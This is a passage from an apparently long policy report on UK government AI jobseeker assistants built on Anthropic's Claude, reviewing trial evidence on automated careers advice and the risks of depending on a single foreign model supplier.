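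Careers advisers have reported some practical problems. CDI's *DWP launches new Find a Job service for joined-up experience* mentions a video review by Chris Webb that pointed out issues with the AI Work Assistant and the new job search. Users of the old job search also have to register again, and their saved CVs don't move with them, although the service's minister promised that people's "context and story" would follow them.

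DWP built the new platform in-house to cut costs and gain flexibility. According to Computer Weekly, the department had earlier trialled three careers products from other organisations, including an AI coach called Bob that wrote personal action plans.

### Local schemes in Barnsley and Liverpool

On 25 August 2026 the government announced two schemes in Barnsley, a town in South Yorkshire that it had named the UK's first "Tech Town". Both teach people to use AI rather than giving them an AI adviser.

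The first course, Getting Job Ready with AI, was due to start in September. According to *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*, it would show jobseekers how to use AI to find vacancies, tailor CVs and cover letters, and prepare for interviews. Jobcentres refer people to the course, which is for those already comfortable with technology.

This training needs to cover the risks of AI-written applications. JobHelp, a government website for jobseekers, warns that employers can quickly recognise them and may reject people for using them. A course that teaches everyone to produce the same polished cover letter could do them more harm than good.

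The other Barnsley scheme, AI Career Launchpad, is a partnership with Barnsley College worth more than £400,000. It will provide paid work placements and six months of training linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship. Applicants can be any age. The first group should start in early 2027, and the government will then make the curriculum free for other colleges to use.

The Liverpool City Region project is for people aged 16 to 24 who are not in education, employment or training, or are at risk of this. Engineers from the Incubator for AI will work inside the region's Combined Authority and its six councils for 12 months from January 2027. The Cabinet Office says they will build publicly owned tools for young jobseekers and careers advisers, and explore how to combine information that different public services already hold. This could help advisers notice sooner when someone needs help. Trained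 professionals will make all decisions about a young person's support.

The project is still at the planning stage. The partners were agreeing their priorities in November, and the announcement didn't name an AI model or supplier. Young people are helping to design the tools, and the work will follow a charter on data and AI that local residents wrote.

### Where the tools overlap

| Tool | Owner | Users | Main functions | AI supplier | Status in early December 2026 |
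|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK assistant | GDS | Jobseekers first | Career advice, training, explaining support, routing, memory | Anthropic | Pilot under way in March; no evaluation apparently published |
| GOV.UK Chat | GDS | GOV.UK app users | Answers from GOV.UK guidance | Anthropic, through Amazon | Open to all app users |
| AI Work Assistant | DWP | People aged 16 and over | Information on jobs, careers and training, alongside Work Hub's job search and CV tools | Anthropic, through Amazon | Three-month trial began in June; no results apparently published |
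| Getting Job Ready with AI | Government pilot with Jobcentre Plus | Barnsley jobseekers comfortable with technology | Training in using AI to look for work | Not stated | Due to start in September |
| AI Career Launchpad | Government and Barnsley College | Barnsley residents of all ages | Training and paid placements for AI-related jobs | Not stated | First learners due in early 2027 |
| Liverpool tools | Incubator for AI and the Combined Authority | People aged 16 to 24 and their advisers | Finding those who need help and guiding them to work or training | Not stated | Work due to start in January 2027 |

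The clearest duplication is between the GOV.UK assistant and DWP's Work Hub. Work Hub already covers careers and training, links to other support, and saves people's CVs and job searches between visits. It also lets them apply for jobs, which neither DSIT nor Anthropic explicitly promised for the assistant in January. In October a peer asked how Work Hub would avoid duplicating other services, but asked only about Jobcentres, and Sherlock didn't mention the GOV.UK assistant.

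The main difference between these services is how they handle benefits. Helen, the invented carer from Leeds, could use Work Hub to find payroll jobs and write a CV that explains her six years away, but its terms rule out advice about her Carer's Allowance. GOV.UK Chat could explain the allowance if she knew to ask, but it would not recommend a job. A work coach could discuss both, though Jobcentres mainly serve people who claim benefits. The GOV.UK assistant could help Helen because it would cover her job search and her benefits in one conversation.

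Still, DWP could fill that gap itself. It pays Helen's benefit, employs the work coaches and already has a careers tool, so it could add benefits information to Work Hub and refer difficult cases to a coach. GDS has a better case where someone's problem involves several departments, such as a parent whose new job affects both Universal Credit and tax-free childcare. Otherwise the government could end up with two Claude-based careers tools that use different instructions and data, give the same person different suggestions, and need their mistakes corrected separately.

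The local schemes overlap less. Barnsley's schemes are courses. Liverpool could have its advisers send young people to Work Hub instead of building another careers chatbot. Its engineers would add more by working on the local data that a national tool doesn't have.

### People who need face-to-face support

Lizzie Crowley of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, welcomed the AI Work Assistant but warned that AI should not replace human insight and trust. She argued that face-to-face support "remains essential" for people furthest from work, who may face serious barriers. She added that employers would need confidence in how the service prepared candidates and matched them to jobs.

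Crowley's statement was a brief reaction to the announcement and cited no research, but DWP's own findings give it some support. The jobseekers its designers spoke to felt overwhelmed and wanted empathy, and the least confident group found job searching so confusing that they avoided applying. Some of them might prefer a chatbot to a Jobcentre, because they can use it at any hour and it won't make them feel judged. But a chatbot can only help people who open it, while a good work coach can ring someone who has missed two appointments to find out why.

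A coach can also help with problems that a better CV won't solve, for instance by persuading an employer to fit someone's hours around hospital treatment. Work Hub would be most useful to people in that position if it quickly put them in touch with a person. The government's campaign page lists careers services that people can reach by phone, by email or in person, but jobseekers must make contact themselves.

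Liverpool's plan comes closest to Crowley's position, because AI would help advisers find young people who may never have asked for support. But the data could wrongly mark someone as likely to drop out, and a teenager may resent a call from a council that seems to know too much about them. Finding more people who need help will also achieve little unless Liverpool has enough advisers to see them.

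## Whether automated advice helps people find work

Neither GDS nor DWP has published figures on whether its AI assistant helps anyone find a job. The best evidence comes from randomised trials of other tools. Chance decides who gets the advice in these trials, so the groups should be similar at the start, and any large difference in employment later is probably due to the advice. Suggesting specific occupations has helped some people find work, particularly those who had been unemployed for a long time, but a general coaching website made no difference to employment in a trial with more than 200,000 people. The trials that tracked employment mostly tested tools much simpler than a chatbot, so they are an imperfect guide to what the assistant would achieve.

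### Suggesting other occupations

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, studied 295 jobseekers in Edinburgh in 2013 and 2014. They came to a computer room once a week for 12 weeks and searched for real vacancies from DWP's job site. For the first three weeks everyone used an ordinary search page. The researchers then offered half of them a different page, which asked for a preferred occupation and listed related ones. These were either jobs that people in that occupation often move into or jobs that needed similar skills according to O*NET, the American database that GOV.UK AI Studio later used in its careers prototype. Users could then search for vacancies in all the listed occupations with one more click.

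The group with the new page got 44% more job interviews. Participants had been getting about 0.6 interviews a week, so this is about one extra interview a month. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard. The gain came from people who had been searching in a narrow range of occupations, whose interviews roughly doubled. Those who already searched widely became more selective and got no more interviews than before.

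There was no sign that the extra interviews led to more jobs. What Works Growth, which summarised the trial, describes the effect on job finding as negative but statistically insignificant. Belot and colleagues say the trial was too small to measure this properly, but they accept that interviews in unfamiliar occupations may be less likely to end in an offer. The page cost £20,000 to design and almost nothing for each additional user, so even a small rise in employment would have made it good value.

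The same researchers next tested the idea on people with much poorer prospects, in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022). From 2019, they worked in Greater Manchester with Ingeus, a company that runs employment support for the government. The 1,394 participants had been unemployed for more than five years on average, and over half had a disability. When people in the treatment group chose an occupation to search for, the company's website suggested up to ten others. It also offered 18 occupations that need no qualifications, for people who had little idea where to start.

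This time the researchers could see who found work. Among the 800 people who searched on the website at least once, those who got suggestions were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to find a job lasting six months or more. In the control group, 16% had found one after ten months. After nine months, 8% of the control group had earned £3,415 in total, and the share was 3 points higher among those who got suggestions. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, and only people who had been unemployed for more than 18 months benefited.

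The other 43% of participants never searched on the website, so they never saw a suggestion. When Belot and colleagues included them, the gains shrank slightly and were no longer statistically significant. Leaving them out was a fair way to test the suggestions, because the website looked the same to both groups until they searched. But a government deciding whether to pay for a service needs to know its effect on everyone offered it, including people who don't use it.

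A later, larger trial gives firmer support. In *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (2025), researchers messaged people looking for work in occupations with few vacancies per jobseeker, suggesting suitable alternatives and comparing the prospects. Most people opened the message, but hardly anyone watched the motivational video that some messages linked to. After 18 months, employment, hours and income were 5% to 6% higher among unemployed people in the weakest job markets.

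### Advice that fits the problem

Suggesting new occupations is less useful to jobseekers whose problem is not their choice of occupation. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a trial with 52,465 people registered with France Travail, the French public employment service. The researchers used survey and administrative data to predict which jobseekers were too pessimistic about their chances. Pessimists tended to search little and accept low pay, so the researchers wrote them a message that encouraged more effort and gave realistic wages to aim for in the occupations they already wanted. Other jobseekers got a standard list of similar occupations.

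Among people with accurate or favourable beliefs, the list increased applications to advertised vacancies by 11% but had no measurable effect on whether they found work. The motivational message worked better for the people it was designed for. Those who had been searching least became 2.9 percentage points more likely to find a job, and those who had been willing to accept the lowest pay became 5.3 points more likely to get a job paying more than their original minimum.

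Some pessimists in the trial found work more often after receiving the list of occupations, even though they largely ignored it. They had sent more speculative applications to employers, and more of them ended up in temporary jobs. Perhaps any message from the employment service would have prompted them to try harder.

In a companion paper, *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026), Crépon, Frot and Gaillac warn against giving everyone the same encouragement or facts. In their model of job search, correcting false beliefs helps pessimists but can discourage optimists. This is the strongest argument in the trial literature for a conversational assistant, because a few questions could show whether someone needs new ideas, more confidence or a realistic view of pay. DWP's homepage for jobseekers already sorts people in a similar way, by how confident and active they feel. But the French researchers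 used a prediction model trained on years of survey answers and employment records, and it is unknown whether Claude could make the same diagnosis from a chat.

### The Bob Emploi trial

Bob Emploi is the closest of the large trials to the assistant in its aims. A French nonprofit built the website with data from the public employment service, to do some of the work of a human adviser. It combined advice on where to look for work with general advice on how to look, but according to VoxEU it did not list vacancies. (It is unclear whether this is the same Bob that DWP later tried out.)

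Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, followed 212,277 jobseekers and encouraged a random 56% of them to try a job search coaching site. The encouragement raised use of the site by 27 percentage points. Users changed their search methods a little, made slightly more use of ordinary employment services and felt more supported, but they did not search for longer or consider a wider range of occupations. The study found no effect on employment over 18 months, either for the whole sample or for any subgroup.

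A trial can miss a real effect if few people use the product, but that is an unlikely explanation here. Suppose the site had made its users 2 points more likely to be in work. Encouragement raised use by 27 points, so employment in the encouraged group would have been higher by:

2 × 0.27 = 0.54 percentage points

With more than 200,000 people, chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 0.2 points, so the researchers would probably have noticed a benefit, though they could have missed a tiny one.

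The lack of vacancies is a more plausible explanation. In Manchester, suggested occupations fed directly into a search for jobs that people could apply for, whereas Bob Emploi's users got a plan and had to carry it out elsewhere. Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that coaching platforms may need to add specific job recommendations. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022), a first version of the study, was blunter and concluded that enthusiasm for such platforms "should be toned down".

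The functions Anthropic listed in January 2026 look worryingly similar to Bob Emploi's. They included career advice and directions to services, but not a search for vacancies. The assistant would be able to hold a conversation and remember it, which could make its advice more specific. Given the French evidence, though, GDS would be wise to connect it to DWP's job search before testing whether it gets people into work.

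### When too many people get the same advice

Advice may help one jobseeker get a job that another would otherwise have got, which economists call displacement. It can also cause crowding, where many people follow the same advice and reduce each other's chances. Either effect can make a small pilot look better than a national service would be.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial designed to measure both kinds of effect. The trial covered all 92,098 people receiving unemployment insurance in Denmark on 17 March 2019, who had to log in to the employment service's website at least once a week. On the website, some saw suggested occupations, some saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, and some saw both. The control group saw general information about the website.

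The researchers also varied how many jobseekers got advice in each area. In ten municipalities, nobody did. Each jobseeker had a 60% chance of getting it in 44 others and a 90% chance in the remaining 44. Because people often look for work in the next town, the researchers measured the share of jobseekers who got advice across each municipality and its neighbours.

A simple comparison of advised and unadvised people showed very little. After a year, those who saw vacancy numbers had earned 1.9% more than the control group, and the other two groups were not significantly different from it. But where fewer than half of jobseekers got advice, the people who saw either suggested occupations or vacancy numbers worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more. Where more than three quarters got it, the gain disappeared. (A shorter account by the same researchers, for IZA World of Labor, puts the gain in the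 first group of areas at "more than 5%", so its exact size is uncertain.)

Unadvised jobseekers did not lose out, and may have benefited slightly. Advised people with similar profiles got similar suggestions, and in areas where nearly everyone had advice, they applied for jobs in occupations where they faced more competition from each other. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies found some traditional job-search programmes harmed people outside them, so the Danish result doesn't rule out such harm elsewhere.

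A hypothetical town shows how both problems can mislead an evaluation. It has 1,000 jobseekers, 500 of whom would find work within six months without help, and 20 vacancies for school cooks that would otherwise go unfilled. In a pilot, GDS gives an assistant to 100 of the jobseekers, and ten who would have stayed unemployed become cooks. So 60% of the users find work, compared with 50% of everyone else. Giving the assistant to all 1,000 people could add at most 20 jobs, a gain of 2 points, because there are only 20 cook vacancies, whereas extrapolating from the pilot's 10-point gain would predict 100 extra jobs.

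Now suppose other local jobseekers would have filled the cooks' jobs anyway. The ten users still get them, but ten of the 900 non-users miss out, so only 440 non-users find work. The pilot looks even better than before, although it hasn't increased the number of people in work.

| | Users in work | Non-users in work | Gain shown by the pilot | Extra jobs in the town during the pilot | Extra jobs if everyone used it |
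|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies nobody else would fill | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 10 | 20 at most |
| Vacancies others would fill | 60% | 48.9% | 11.1 points | 0 | 0 |

Real towns are somewhere in between, and employers might create more jobs if they could hire more easily. Displacement can also be worthwhile. Belot and colleagues argue that it may be better for a vacancy to go to someone who has been unemployed for years, because a person who lost a job last month will probably find another soon.

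Crowding is not inevitable either. In the trial of jobseekers in occupations with poor prospects, two thirds got suggestions and still did better than the rest, according to a draft by Belot, de Koning and colleagues. The Danish researchers also found that suggested occupations worked best for people who started in weak job markets. An assistant could limit its suggestions to people like these, or suggest different occupations to different users. The risk is that one model with one set of instructions will give thousands of people in the same city the same two or three ideas.

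### CV software, chatbots and human contact

Good evidence supports one narrow kind of automated help, which is correcting the writing in CVs. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a trial with nearly half a million people joining an online marketplace for freelance work. Those who got help from the software were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. But this was short-term online work, and the trial took place before chatbots made polished writing available to everyone, so a clean CV probably stands out less now.

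*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial of Leon, a career coach that, like the GOV.UK assistant, runs on Claude. The researchers asked 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and the US, to set three career goals for the next month. One group first talked to Leon for about 22 minutes, a second answered written questions on the same topics, and a third got no help.

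Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages for the 323 people in the final analysis were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. People who used Leon reported more progress than those who had no help, but the difference between Leon and the questionnaire could be chance. Leon made people feel more accountable for their goals, perhaps because it asked follow-up questions and arranged to check in later. That could matter for jobseekers, many of whom find it hard to keep going. However, the participants already had jobs, they judged their own progress, and two weeks is too short to change a career.

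AI can also affect employment without advising anyone directly. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) studied 2,209 adults whom Swiss officials were placing around the country, some with the help of an algorithm. Employment improved, but the algorithm influenced where people were sent to live, which is a much stronger intervention than a suggestion they can ignore.

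A trial registered in Kenya may provide better evidence on chatbots. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) will compare guidance from AI, from people and from both together among about 4,000 jobseekers. It will also test whether AI should only make a recommendation or also persuade people and help them act on it. The main measures are employment, earnings and how well the job suits the person, six to nine months later. This is close to what the UK would need to know, although the results may not carry over to a country with Jobcentres and Universal Credit.

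Human contact sets a high standard for automated advice. *Online Buddies for Job Seekers* (de Koning, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform that put unemployed people in touch with former jobseekers. After 13 to 18 months, those with access were 6 percentage points more likely to be in work and earned €226 a month more. As in Manchester, the benefit went mainly to the long-term unemployed. A buddy can share experience and sympathise in a way that software can't, so GDS could reasonably test an assistant that introduces jobseekers to buddies.

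### What an evaluation of the assistant would need to measure

Ian Murray said the pilot's final reporting would consider the assistant's value. To judge that, GDS would need to know whether people offered the assistant found work sooner than similar people who weren't, what they earned and whether the jobs lasted. Job interviews are a useful early sign, but the Edinburgh trial shows why an evaluation shouldn't rely on them alone.

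It should also follow people for at least a year. In Denmark, people who saw suggested occupations had earned 2.4% more than the control group after six months, but by twelve months the difference was no longer significant. The benefit of seeing vacancy numbers grew over the same period, so a six-month study could have led to the wrong choice of tool. A longer study needn't cost much, because DWP already receives claimants' pay from employers' tax returns to calculate Universal Credit. GDS would need a survey only for things the records leave out, such as interviews and whether people like their new jobs.

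Use of the assistant is supposed to be optional, so GDS couldn't assign people to use it. GDS could instead invite people at random, as the Bob Emploi researchers did, and compare everyone invited with people who weren't. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since people who choose to try a careers tool are probably already more motivated.

The trial would have to be large. If half of jobseekers normally found work within the study period, GDS would need about 8,700 people, split equally between the two groups, to have a good chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point improvement in the share finding work. If only half of those invited used the assistant, the difference between the groups would fall to 1.5 points, and GDS would need about 35,000 people. The app pilot of GOV.UK Chat had 641 users, which was enough to check answers but too few to detect an effect on employment.

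To find out what happens to non-users, GDS would also have to vary the share of people it invited in different areas, as the Danish researchers did. This is the hardest part to arrange and could easily be left out, but it matters because the assistant was always planned as a national service. GDS should also decide which alternatives the assistant needs to outperform. Jobseekers can already use Work Hub or a commercial chatbot, and the Leon trial shows that a good list of questions may do nearly as well as a conversation with Claude.

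User satisfaction can't replace any of this. It is cheap to measure, and GDS reported it for Chat. But in several trials the early signs were encouraging and the result that mattered was not:

| Trial | Encouraging sign | Later or more important result |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh occupation suggestions | 44% more interviews | No sign of more jobs |
| Bob Emploi | Users felt more supported | No effect on employment over 18 months |
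| France Travail, occupation suggestions for people with accurate or favourable beliefs | 11% more applications to advertised vacancies | No measurable effect on finding work |
| Leon | Higher user ratings than the questionnaire at first | No significant difference in progress |

An email campaign in Sweden, tested in an experiment with more than 200,000 jobseekers, did worse still. ROA's *Motivating Job Seekers* reports that 72% of recipients opened the emails, but the emails did not help people find jobs. The supportive ones reduced applications and slightly lowered employment. GDS should take that result seriously, because chatbots tend to be supportive and people generally like them for it.

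Jobseekers also can't easily judge the advice when they get it. They can say whether a conversation was pleasant and clear, but they can't know what would have happened without it. Donna, the invented parent considering a shop job, might give full marks in a survey to an assistant that overstated what she would keep from her wages by more than £150 a month, because she would discover the error only later.

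## Dependence on Anthropic and the criticism of it

If the assistant helped people find work, the government would have a national service running on an American company's model. Two of the announced terms offer some protection, though neither covers replacing Claude. The government was to own the product, and Anthropic's engineers would work beside GDS staff so that the government could, as Anthropic put it, "independently maintain the system".

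### How the dependence could build up

GDS sends text to Claude and gets text back, but can't keep its own copy of the model. Anthropic decides which versions to offer, how they behave and when to retire them. A new version might be better at most things but worse at asking a question before it answers, and GDS would have to test it to find this out. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic announced any protection against such changes. Ownership of the product almost certainly doesn't include Claude, and the engineers can't hand the model over when they leave.

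GOV.UK Chat and DWP's AI Work Assistant both use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and the GOV.UK assistant probably does too, though neither partner has said so. Bedrock offers models from several companies, so GDS could replace Claude and stay with Amazon fairly easily. Leaving Amazon would be harder because an Amazon model built Chat's index of GOV.UK guidance. The index wouldn't work with another company's model, so GDS would have to process every passage again.

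This reliance on American cloud companies is normal in the public sector. According to a Computer Weekly analysis reported by The Next Web (2026), 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud services in 2023/24. Those cloud companies or their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that went to major technology suppliers. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft had entrenched market power, but accepted voluntary commitments from them instead of imposing binding rules. The plans for the assistant included no public protection specific to the cloud.

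A less visible dependence comes from the instructions that GDS and Anthropic write for Claude and adjust after each round of tests, because another model might follow them differently. For example, Claude might respond to "ask about the user's circumstances before discussing benefits" with two sensible questions, and another model might respond with nine. If the government owns the product, it should own these instructions and could give them to a new supplier as a starting point.

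The tests are more useful than the instructions. With 2,000 made-up jobseeker questions and experts' notes on what a good answer to each must contain, GDS could find out within days whether another model was good enough. It would need to be careful about using Claude to grade the answers, because a model may give higher marks to answers in its own style.

The promise that Anthropic's engineers will work beside GDS staff helps most with skills. Chad Bond of Zaizi, a technology supplier, told Think Digital Partners (2025) that the government had broken the hold of the old IT contractors but "never built up" the internal capability to match. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, likewise found that the public sector needs more people with digital skills. Months of work with Anthropic's engineers should help, since much of what they can teach,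 such as how to test an agent or limit what it may do, applies to any model. But some of it applies only to Claude, and staff who know Claude well will lean towards it when they next choose a model. They may also leave, perhaps for Anthropic's growing London office.

All of this affects the price, because a supplier can charge more when leaving is expensive. Imagine that a rival would supply a model for £2 million a year, and that moving to it would cost GDS £3 million in rewritten instructions, new tests and staff time. Over a three-year contract, the rival would really cost:

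(3 × £2 million) + £3 million = £9 million

Anthropic could charge almost £3 million a year, half as much again as the rival, and still be the cheaper choice. If GDS had prepared well enough to switch for £600,000, the limit would fall to £2.2 million a year. (All these figures are invented.)

Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, described the usual result in WIRED's *Palantir Contracts Have Become 'An Unacceptable Point of Weakness,' UK Politicians Warn*: "over time, we'll get more expensive and worse services". She was talking about Palantir, a data analytics company with large government contracts. Competition between AI companies may keep prices down, but DSIT and Anthropic announced neither a price nor a price cap for the period after the free pilot.

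### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic doesn't fully control access to its models either. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, and that it disagreed with them. According to informationmatters, in *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't distinguish Americans from everyone else in real time.

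The British government asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a source who gave the request "zero chance". The US government withdrew the order for everyone on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. His statement is not reassuring for a foreign government that plans to use such models to advise its own citizens.

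The cut-off probably had no effect on GOV.UK. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, too short a time for GDS or DWP to have tested it and moved a service to it. informationmatters wrote that a British hospital or bank "standing on Claude" had lost its service, but only one using either of the two suspended models would have.

A public service that runs on a slightly older model is therefore safer from an order aimed at the newest capabilities, but the US government could use the same export controls against an older model or another American company. In the same month, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners that the US government had approved. Moving the assistant from Claude to an OpenAI model would protect GDS against a dispute with Anthropic but not against one with the US government.

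The episode gave critics of the government's approach a concrete example. Ministers had argued that Britain could have enough leverage over other countries without owning every part of a technology. In Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Onwurah replied that without a realistic plan the UK risked having its access "cut off at the whim of its partners". Researchers from Oxford gave MPs a similar warning in July, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). In September one of GOV.UK's founders also warned about this dependence, according to Koopman's *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not really dispute the problem and said the restrictions showed why Britain needed more "sovereign AI capability".

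### Maintaining the software and replacing Claude

If the partnership goes well, GDS could maintain the system without Anthropic's engineers. This means it could fix faults, update the links to courses, rewrite Claude's instructions and investigate bad answers, so the government wouldn't have to pay Anthropic for every small change.

If GDS lost access to Claude, it would have to choose another model, adapt the instructions, make sure the new model used each tool correctly, repeat the accuracy and safety tests and revise its data protection assessment. Until that work was finished, the assistant would either be offline or run on a model that GDS hadn't tested properly. A team could be very good at maintaining the assistant without ever having tried to replace its model.

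The Government Digital Service (GDS) has changed model suppliers once, when it moved Chat from OpenAI's models to Claude. It also says it built Chat to "upgrade to new models as they become available", though this could mean only newer versions of Claude, a much smaller change than moving to another company's model. Sam Dub of the Chat team went a little further, saying that GDS keeps its choice of model "under regular review". His team also uses smaller models where it can to save energy, so Chat doesn't use Claude for every task.

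The assistant would be harder than Chat to move to another provider's model, because an agent has to choose which functions to use, give them the right details and interpret notes saved weeks earlier. A replacement model might write equally good English but make mistakes in these tasks, such as searching for courses in the wrong town.

The best protection against a cut-off is a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on computers they control. A foreign government or a supplier can't switch off a copy that GDS already has. GDS tested open-source models for Chat but put accuracy first and chose Claude.

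That was a reasonable decision, but AI is, as Dub put it, a "fast-moving space", so the result may not last. GDS would also need to run a new comparison for the assistant, because a model that explains published guidance well may still give poor careers advice.

An open model also needs computers that somebody has to pay for and keep running. Emily Lambert, then a data scientist at the Department for Business and Trade, described the department's use of self-hosted models in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (2025). So the government has some experience of hosting models, but processing a department's data is a much smaller job than answering the public at all hours.

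The government did choose an open approach for the Meta-funded tools it announced the same day as the assistant. According to the law firm CMS, departments will be able to run, inspect and adapt those tools themselves, which reduces their dependence on any one company's product.

GDS could get much of this benefit while still using Claude. It could keep an open-weight model in reserve, run it through the assistant's tests every few months and publish the results. If Claude scored 90% and the reserve 86%, GDS would know roughly how much worse the assistant would perform for users if access to Claude were suddenly cut off. Anthropic would also know during price negotiations that GDS could leave.

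### Dependence across government

It is hard to tell how far other parts of government depend on one company's model. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that public spending on digital technology was "not particularly comprehensively mapped". If the US government suspended another model, officials might have to ask each department whether it was affected.

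A list built from departments' existing transparency records could fill part of the gap. The Government Digital Service, for example, named Anthropic in its record for Chat. The list would miss tools without a published record, apparently including the assistant.

The committee thinks the government is "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers. It wants a "period of over-correction", in which departments would have to reopen contracts to competition and use open-source standards, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The committee also asked for a fully costed exit plan for the NHS data platform that Palantir runs, due by the end of 2026. *Tech Giants and Giant slayers* (2026), a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that digital sovereignty would also reduce costs and help the economy.

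An exit plan is the most useful of these ideas for the assistant, and it would be easiest to write now, before millions of people might be using the service. The government could refuse to move from the pilot to a national rollout without one. Compulsory competition would help less on its own, because rivals would still lack what Anthropic had learned from the pilot.

People who want GDS to depend less on Anthropic should acknowledge that if it chose a less accurate model to be more independent, jobseekers would get more wrong answers. Donna, the invented parent deciding whether to take a shop job, has more to lose from a mistake about her Universal Credit than from the nationality of the company that made the model. That is a reason to test alternatives properly before switching, but it doesn't justify having no alternatives.

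### Tester, regulator and customer

The government has three relationships with Anthropic, and they can conflict. AISI tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, ministers decide what rules AI companies should follow, and GDS and DWP build services on Claude. Officials whose service depends on Claude have reason to hope that AISI finds nothing serious and that no new rule makes the model more expensive or takes it off the market.

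In 2025, a critic of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, said the government "can't effectively regulate these companies" while "baking them into its inner workings" (*UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*). He also wanted the government to keep open records of the tools' mistakes so that it could regularly reconsider using them. The same rule would be sensible for the GOV.UK assistant, whichever company supplied the model.

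The roles already overlap. AISI helped with Chat's safeguards, so it would partly be judging its own work if it later assessed Chat's safety. Anthropic also relied on AISI's reputation when it objected to the suspension of Fable 5, listing AISI among the organisations that had together spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards.

The break-up of DSIT put GDS, which owns the assistant, and AISI, which tests the model, in separate departments. But AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, where it sits alongside the officials whose job is to get public bodies to use more AI.

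The usual defence is that a government learns about AI by working with the people who make it. Anthropic called building expertise in AI and AI safety within government "a central goal" of the partnership. This is a good argument, because AISI can't test an unreleased model unless the company cooperates, and a civil servant who has spent months finding out where Claude fails will probably write better rules than one who has only read Anthropic's reports. A government that bought nothing from AI companies would have fewer conflicts of interest but would know less about the technology it regulates.

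However, expertise doesn't remove the conflict, and the close relationship hasn't guaranteed access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to AISI first, even though it was working, or had recently worked, with GDS. Nobody appears to have shown that the UK softened a test or dropped a rule for Anthropic's benefit, but the concern is that outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. Two fairly ordinary precautions would help. AISI could commit to publishing its findings on any model that a public service uses, and the officials who negotiate with Anthropic as a supplier could stay out of decisions about regulating it.

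### The charge of irony

In the week that DSIT announced Anthropic would help build the jobseeker assistant, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) on 26 January, the day before the announcement. Briefly's *Anthropic helps UK.gov to build chatbot for job seekers* reported the announcement alongside the essay and quoted Amodei's warning that the short-term transition would be "unusually painful".

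Headlines called this ironic, according to gend.co's *Anthropic × UK Government. What It Really Means for Public‑Sector AI*. The article defended the project as a chance to modernise public services, as long as the government keeps control of its data and measures results. Gend.co promotes AI at work, so its support isn't surprising.

A better defence is that Amodei also proposed remedies in the essay, including a progressive tax that could target AI companies' unusually large profits, as Fortune (2026) reported. Expecting many people to lose their jobs is consistent with helping to build a service for them, and it would be odder for a company with that forecast to take no interest in jobseekers.

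The criticism is stronger when it is about scale. Careers advice can help someone find a vacancy, but it can't replace half of all entry-level office jobs. If Amodei is right, the assistant would be a very small response to a problem his own industry is causing. Anthropic also stands to benefit both from selling Claude to employers who then need fewer staff and from gaining a prestigious government project to help the people affected. This point is weaker for now because Anthropic isn't being paid for the pilot.

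Amodei's forecast has shifted. In May 2025 he said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In January he used the milder word "disrupt", although Fortune still described the jobs as being eliminated. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by May 2026 he was "changing the narrative". Two months later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Both men could be right, because Amodei was making a forecast and McCrory was describing what had happened so far.

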